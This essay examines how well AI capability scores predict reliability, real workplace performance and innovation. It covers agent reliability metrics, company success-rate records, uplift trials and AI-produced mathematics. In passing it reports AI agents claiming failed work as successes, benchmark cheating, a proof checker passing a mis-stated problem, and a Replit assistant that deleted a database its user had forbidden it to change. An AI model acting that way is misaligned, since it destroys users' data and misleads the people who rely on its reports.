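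The two arguments lead to different predictions about work that is slow or difficult to check. If varied training produces general learners, models should improve at such work about as fast as at games and code. If the gains come from checkable rewards, models should improve at it more slowly. METR found in November that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. This fits the argument about rewards, but the finding compares levels of performance, not rates of improvement.

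## Testing whether measured capability holds in real work

An employer who hands work to an AI agent needs to know more than its average score. An agent that passes 90% of its tests may fail on a different 10% every day, or fail whenever somebody words a request unusually, and it may report its failures as successes. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats a task or attempts a slightly changed version. Testers measure it by running each task several times under varied conditions. They can then compare the results with records of actual work.

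### Ten steps at 90%

Errors can compound over the steps of a job, as they can over the tokens of an answer. If a single mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step job with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
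| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Mistakes in real jobs often do less damage than this. If an agent that gets 90% of steps right notices and repairs half its mistakes, its effective rate rises to 95%, and it finishes about 60% of ten-step jobs. Mistakes may also cluster. An agent that gets every step right in nine jobs out of ten, and every step wrong in the tenth, also has a 90% rate per step, but it finishes 90% of its jobs. The rate per step therefore can't replace a test of the whole job.

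### Measuring four kinds of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton took four properties from the way engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety they mean only that errors do limited damage.

To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records the share of runs that succeed, p:

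consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table compares two imaginary agents with the same average success rate. Agent A always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks, while agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
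| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Consistency, over many runs | 1 | 0.04 |

A developer who reported the best of five attempts would put B far ahead. B is better if a program can check every attempt and keep one that works. If nobody can check the results easily, A is more useful, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

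Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", so testers reword an agent's tasks and divide its accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, the agent's robustness to rewording is 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues used the same ratio to measure robustness to tools that break and to databases that return their fields in a different order or format.

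For predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 1, and compares the answer, c, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Three hypothetical agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always claims to be certain and scores 0.70. The second always gives its confidence as 70% and scores 0.79. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate, but its users can't tell which results to check. The third gives 95% when it has succeeded and 10% when it has failed. It scores 0.995, and its users can safely check only the results it doubts. This ability to tell successes from failures is called discrimination.

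The severity of errors enters through a formula for risk:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a moderate violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.98 for safety, while one that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, even though it might delete a customer's records once in every hundred tasks. Because an average hides this kind of danger, they report safety separately from their overall reliability score. In 2025, for example, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database after its user had forbidden such changes.

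### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

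Every model attempted each task five times. The team also ran the tasks with rewordings, changed data formats, and a 20% chance that a tool would fail. They used a language model to check for violations. The team turned off random word selection where the software allowed it, but the models' results still varied between runs.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. They handled broken tools well but handled reworded instructions poorly, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

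Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Most of their violations were minor or moderate, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse at it than earlier ones.

The way the team built the overall score makes it a poor measure of how far reliability lags. Two-ninths of the score comes from handling broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. Consistency can also fall when a model gets better. If a model used to fail a task in all five runs and now succeeds in three, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, though most users would prefer the new model. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large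 ones. The team's explanation is that large models know more ways to solve a problem.

Predictability has the opposite bias, because greater accuracy raises it without any improvement in self-knowledge. A calibrated agent that always gives the same confidence scores 0.79 if it succeeds 70% of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. The separate measures are therefore better evidence than the total. The most worrying result among them is the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, because a person can work with an agent that fails often if it is clear when it has failed.

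The sample is also too small to estimate the rate of rare disasters well. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if an agent made no serious error in 130 independent runs, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2.3%. The strictest industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent meets this standard. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't establish how reliable the stronger models of autumn 2026 are.

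An agent can be less reliable if someone checks its work before it takes effect. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants while the tools were still unreliable, because they could review the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but unfit to run a customer-service desk by itself.

### Records from inside OpenAI

Company records cover work that somebody needed done. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own, grouping the tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

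| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and sorted them by estimated human time. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any graph point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November, but success and length are still estimates rather than test results.

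Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort a success rate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 tasks have no clear outcome, and that agents succeed at 46% of the other 80. The true success rate could then be anything from 37% to 57%. OpenAI hasn't said the share is 20%, but research produces a lot of work whose value is still unclear when it is finished.

The success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. In the September data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that finished 70% of such tasks, with help on half of those, would have an unaided success rate of 35%. The overall rate is the right one for judging whether an agent is useful to work with, but judging whether it can replace a researcher requires the unaided rate.

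Success varied far more between kinds of work than between the two task lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such an uneven profile "jagged" and argue that researchers should measure the unevenness itself.

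Because success rates vary so much between tasks, the overall rate can change when researchers delegate different work, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose a company's agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring at 79% success and inference code at 25%. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 47% although the agents are no better. OpenAI warned of this problem, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also reports a 72% success rate for answering technical questions.

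Some evidence suggests the mix did shift towards easier work. In September OpenAI reported that technical help and monitoring had grown especially fast between January and August, and those are the two kinds of work with the highest known success rates. But it also reported that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating October's success rate with March's mix of tasks, or by giving an old model and a new one the same sample of past requests.

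Researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The agents still need close supervision because, as TechRadar notes, work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. In the Princeton team's terms, this is a problem of predictability, which a higher average success rate doesn't solve.

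### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such records show a huge gap between benchmarks and real work. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's, but for a single period, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Naam puts the 80% time horizon at 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes on Google's. Horizons estimated from capability scores are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

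Naam estimated those longer horizons by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, and nobody measured them directly. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that horizon, the gaps would still be large, at 15-fold and 27-fold, though Mythos is an Anthropic model and the work was done elsewhere. One reanalysis of METR's data also put the error in its 80% horizons at an order of magnitude, so a ratio as precise as 33 deserves little trust.

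Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure in the agents' favour, raising it to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so if Google's researchers also made impossible requests, his ratio for Google is somewhat too high.

A bigger difficulty is that an hour may not mean the same thing in the two sets of data. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and in its experiment such people took 5 to 18 times as long as those who maintained the code. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and replies that his gaps are much larger. But dividing by ten would reduce those gaps from 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1. The full correction applies only if OpenAI and Google estimated the time of an expert who already knew the code, rather than that of a competent newcomer.

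Instructions also differ between benchmarks and real work. A benchmark task has to state everything the agent needs, because nobody will be there to answer questions. In real work, a researcher can start with a vague request and explain more later. If only unaided successes count, a task that needed this ordinary back-and-forth counts as a failure, which makes the comparison unfair to the agents as a test of ability. But people do work this way, so an employer who wants to leave an agent alone has to plan for incomplete requests.

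A constant 33-fold gap would only push the forecasts back by about 20 months if horizons double every four months, since 33 is about five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve, of the type METR uses, to each month's two rates. The fit treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

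| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the horizon at 80% hardly changed. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore seems right at 80%, the success rate he chose, and mostly wrong at 50%. The curve of success against task length flattened because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. Changes in what researchers delegate would affect both.

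METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is still five times the 133 minutes in the table. By October OpenAI had released a stronger model. Even on this comparison, an agent's benchmark horizon is a bad guide to how long a task people can safely give it at work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

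### Work that no program can score

OpenAI's agents at least did tasks whose outcomes someone could usually judge within a day. Understanding AI points out that in real workplaces a task is often tied up with other tasks and other people, and sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. Early evidence on such conditions was discouraging. Witkin notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks. Those models are long out of date, and performance from one model to the next was improving about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half.

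Companies can't easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included in METR's November update some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

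METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If none of the designs was useful, a model can clear the bar without producing a useful design. The ratings are also only ordinal, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton team, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

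Anyone who repeats such a test should mix human and model designs, hide who made each one, and have several experts score each design. Disagreement among the experts limits what a score can mean. If two philosophers agree about only 70% of arguments, a model that agrees with each of them 70% of the time does as well as they do, even though it would be marked wrong on 30% of arguments if either philosopher's answers were treated as correct.

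Evidence that models are weak wherever checking is hard is mixed. OpenAI's FrontierScience test seems to support the idea. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions and 25% on open-ended research tasks. But the research tasks may simply have been harder, and the comparison includes no human scores.

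*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations of this kind on METR's data and found little or no support for any of them. Its author mostly attributes this to the data and the method of analysis, which is reasonable because METR's original tasks were all scored automatically. METR has suggested that agents do especially well on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, because its tasks have precise specifications that a program can check and because companies may already train on similar tasks. If checking rather than training explains the results, models should also do well on precise tasks that no company has trained for.

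### Do people finish sooner?

A randomised trial avoids most arguments about how to score an agent, because it measures how long people take to finish their work. In 2025 Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the team randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

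The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected beforehand to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and does not extend to the agents of late 2026. The mistaken estimates are of more lasting interest because they give good reason to distrust surveys in which staff at AI companies estimate how much faster they have become.

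METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had returned from the original trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because some programmers refused to join, as they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing programmers and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit.

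METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

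The two models came out about four months apart, so this is a large gain for such a short time. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, which researchers could score exactly by timing it. The design compares only the two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Researchers could next use it on a task where participants must decide for themselves what is worth doing, and have experts judge the results without knowing which model each person had.

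## Testing whether capability brings innovation

In METR's pilot, people used Fable 5 to speed up an existing program. Someone else had set the goal, and success could be measured by timing the program. Innovation is harder to judge, because someone must compare a result with what is already known to establish that it is new, and its value may not be clear until others have tried to use it.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5's search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

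Researchers look for evidence of innovation in expert ratings, solutions to open problems, adoption by other people and the diversity of many outputs. Experts can rate an idea quickly, but they are predicting its worth. A solution to a famous open problem is very probably new, though the solver usually didn't choose the problem. Adoption is the most direct evidence of value, but it takes time and depends partly on publicity. Researchers have to measure diversity separately, because a thousand results that each look good may be variations on one idea.

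### Rating ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Some researchers wrote ideas, and others scored ideas without knowing where they came from. For the AI entries, an agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A model also rewrote every idea in the same style so the writing wouldn't reveal the idea's origin.

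On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8, but the AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility. The experts ranked the ideas they submitted, on average, only a little above the middle of their own past ideas, so these weren't their best. The reviewers also agreed very little. When the team split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas belonged at the top or the bottom 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

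In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the team then tested whether the highly rated ideas led to better research. Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed each idea. The table shows how much the average ratings changed between proposal and paper, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

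| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

For effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, and the human ideas from 4.83 to 4.78. The AI ideas lost their 1.17-point lead and ended 0.65 points behind. That deficit isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as one observation, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

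Effectiveness ratings fell because reviewers of a proposal have to guess how well a method will work, while reviewers of a paper can look at the experiments. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Perhaps the first reviewers rated proposals as more novel when they found them exciting, in which case early novelty ratings partly measure promise.

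The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and covered a single field, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The method is expensive, but it still matters because the cheaper alternatives are worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviewers, language models concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty.

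### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematicians can establish with more certainty whether a result is correct. For the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems. Solving any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had done it. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and can use an offline library of papers but not the internet.

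GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. At about the same time, it scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, so an ordinary benchmark score was a very poor guide to success on open problems. But 3% is remarkable for problems this difficult. With only two successes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

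By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had solved many of those at once with an unreleased model. The 17 aren't comparable with Astra's two, because most attempts outside the benchmark didn't follow its limits. Still, a quarter of the problems open in August were solved within three months. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

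Testing on a fixed set of problems also shows how much the failed attempts cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that the text its model generated to find ten new results in August would cost about $2,000, or $200 per result. On the benchmark, Astra's two solutions came from a run with a maximum budget of $20,400, so each could have cost up to $10,200. The August problems may have been easier, but the August estimate also covers only successful attempts, which makes the cost per result look low.

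### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. At most about 9% of these therefore led to a published result, and some of those results are only partial.

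The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. He advised people to treat the claim that one agent solved problems from one prompt as unverified until others can replicate it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI hasn't released the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

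The checking was far from complete by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If the same share applies to the 372 problems, more than 200 of them depend on people to check the proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated one and the other two relied on it. Retraction Watch adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

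Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but this is only a minimum number of failures and can't be used as an error rate, because experts hadn't examined most of the manuscripts closely. Sutherland expects most to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. If most survive close examination, they will be strong evidence that a capable model can produce new mathematics across many areas. The value of that mathematics to other mathematicians is less certain.

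### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, if a problem concerns all positive whole numbers but the Lean version accidentally includes zero, a model could disprove the statement by using zero as a counterexample. The proof would pass the check without solving the original problem. For the Erdős benchmark, Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had translated by machine, and the checking software accepts only proofs of the identical statement.

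In September, OpenAI published its most famous result, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution anyway. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

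NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof in the 166-page paper is technically correct but have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians want to solve such problems largely because the methods may be useful elsewhere, but they need to understand a method before they can reuse it.

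OpenAI's next claim of this kind was that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory exists in a strict mathematical sense. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI still hadn't released.

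The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang-Mills proof a "very important milestone", but he doubts it will change how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. On his account, the field mostly lacked skilled labour, which a capable model can supply in bulk. He expects the second half of the problem to be much harder, because it has no such earlier work to build on.

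Other mathematicians took up an earlier AI result much faster. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, mathematicians were solving other important problems with related techniques. This is good evidence of innovation because the method was new and other people used it.

Important results can also go unnoticed. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found one in a long OpenAI preprint of 24 November on matrix multiplication, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. An intermediate step appears to prove that checking a list for duplicates requires more than a certain number of logic gates, a kind of result researchers had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and Zamir isn't sure anyone there had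 noticed it. In early December it still hadn't been peer reviewed or fully verified in Lean.

Expert review is therefore becoming a bottleneck. Scientific American reports that reviewing a mathematical proof usually takes half a year or more. The organisers of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, shortened the process by paying experts to meet for two days and grade the answers. A model that needs three hours per result can produce results much faster than mathematicians can judge which are worth using.

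### Who made the discovery?

An AI can produce a new and valuable result without deserving most of the credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on Navier-Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution, and they alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Alpöge works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so both sides have a commercial interest in how the dispute is resolved.

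Anthropic also faced a dispute that month, after it said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both statements can be true, but the public evidence isn't enough to work out how much of the discovery depended on Claude and how much on what the group had told it.

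Researchers could investigate this by repeating the work with and without the disputed information. If a model reaches the discovery in nine of ten runs when its prompt contains a laboratory's findings, and in none of ten when it doesn't, the findings were essential. If other experts who receive the same findings fail to make the discovery, the model contributed something essential too. The test works only if the company keeps dated records of its prompts and the model hasn't learned the answer from publications in the meantime.

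### Giving an agent the whole project

In most of these cases, somebody gave the model a precise question. Researchers also have to decide which experiments would answer a vague question and what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call shadow evaluations to test whether agents can do this. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's work. The agent can't have read the answer, and the graders know the problem well from their own research.

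The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

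Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the models were no longer the strongest by autumn. The authors might also undervalue an approach different from their own. In a stronger test, human teams would answer the same questions, and the authors would grade all the reports without knowing who wrote them. Still, the failure is consistent with METR's finding that none of the evaluations its models designed was useful, and in both tests the agents could do the technical work.

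### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's ideas while reducing the range of ideas that a group produces. Suppose ten people each propose a different project, and each project has a 10% chance of leading to a breakthrough. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 65%. If AI raises each project's chance to 12% but the ten people propose only three different projects between them, the group's chance falls to 32%.

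*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment with about 300 writers of very short stories. Some writers worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those by writers without AI. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories by writers with AI were about 10% more similar to one another.

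Each writer in that experiment had the same model. Using several models might not add much variety, because their outputs are similar too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave many language models open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Si and his colleagues found similar repetition in research ideas. Of the 4,000 rough ideas their agent generated on each topic, only about 200 were not duplicates.

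Science as a whole may be narrowing as well. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and the scientists who followed up its papers interacted 22% less with one another.

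This study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't, so AI may not have caused the differences. Successful scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and AI is most useful in fields that already have plenty of data. Most of the papers predate today's language models. The experiment with stories gives better evidence of causation because the researchers assigned the AI at random, but a story differs from a scientific project in many ways.

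OpenAI's manuscripts cover geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, it would weaken the case that models only answer questions people give them.

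### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Developers may cause some of the narrowing when they train models. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose more often among those it could already find. To test this, they compared models before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

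pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In this example, a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 45% | 50% |
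| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training makes the model far more useful to someone who wants one good answer. But a mathematician who can check a hundred attempts automatically would do better with the original model, which still has a chance of solving the harder problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better when allowed a few attempts, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed many. The team concluded that the training had mostly raised the probability of solutions the original models could already produce.

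With enough attempts, a model can get a correct answer under pass@k by luck. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and his colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to address this. Guessing is less of a problem for computer programs, which have to pass tests.

In a more direct reply, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve in any of its attempts. Short training on familiar problems may therefore narrow a model's search, while longer and more varied training can extend it.

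These experiments used small models by 2026 standards. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to believe that trained models can only repeat solutions from their training data, since nobody had published those proofs. But they don't settle the dispute, because an untrained version of the same model might also have found them after a huge number of attempts. Outsiders can't test this on an unreleased model.

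### More code than products

In software, researchers can compare how much code developers write with how much software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). A release is a version that a developer makes available to users, so releases are closer to innovation than lines of code are, and downloads are closer than releases.

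At the upper figure, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its former level and releases rose to 1.3 times theirs, so each unit of activity led to less than half as many releases as before. This would happen if coding were only one of several steps before a release. If releases rise as a power of coding activity, the exponent here is about 0.25. With the same exponent, the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would lead to only 1.7 times as many releases, though a large company may not follow a pattern found among other developers.

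The counts could understate the benefit if developers are putting more into each release or writing programs that only they use, and overstate it if developers are splitting the same work into more releases. Downloads measure popularity, so they would miss a specialised tool that a few laboratories find indispensable. But if AI had produced a large amount of valuable new software for the public, downloads should have risen noticeably.

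### A delay or a missing ability?

One explanation is that innovation follows capability after a delay. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. Similarly, software companies may need new ways to test and review code, and mathematicians may need time to rewrite proofs in a usable form. The number of solutions to open problems rose quickly during 2026, which supports this explanation in fields where a computer can check the result.

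The other explanation is that innovation needs abilities that capability scores mostly leave out, such as choosing a worthwhile question, noticing an important result and explaining it so that others can build on it. The failed NeurIPS projects and the theorem that nobody at OpenAI announced both support this. It would also explain why AI ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out. As Kelly objects, experiments take time, which further limits innovation in laboratory sciences, where ideas are also getting harder to find.

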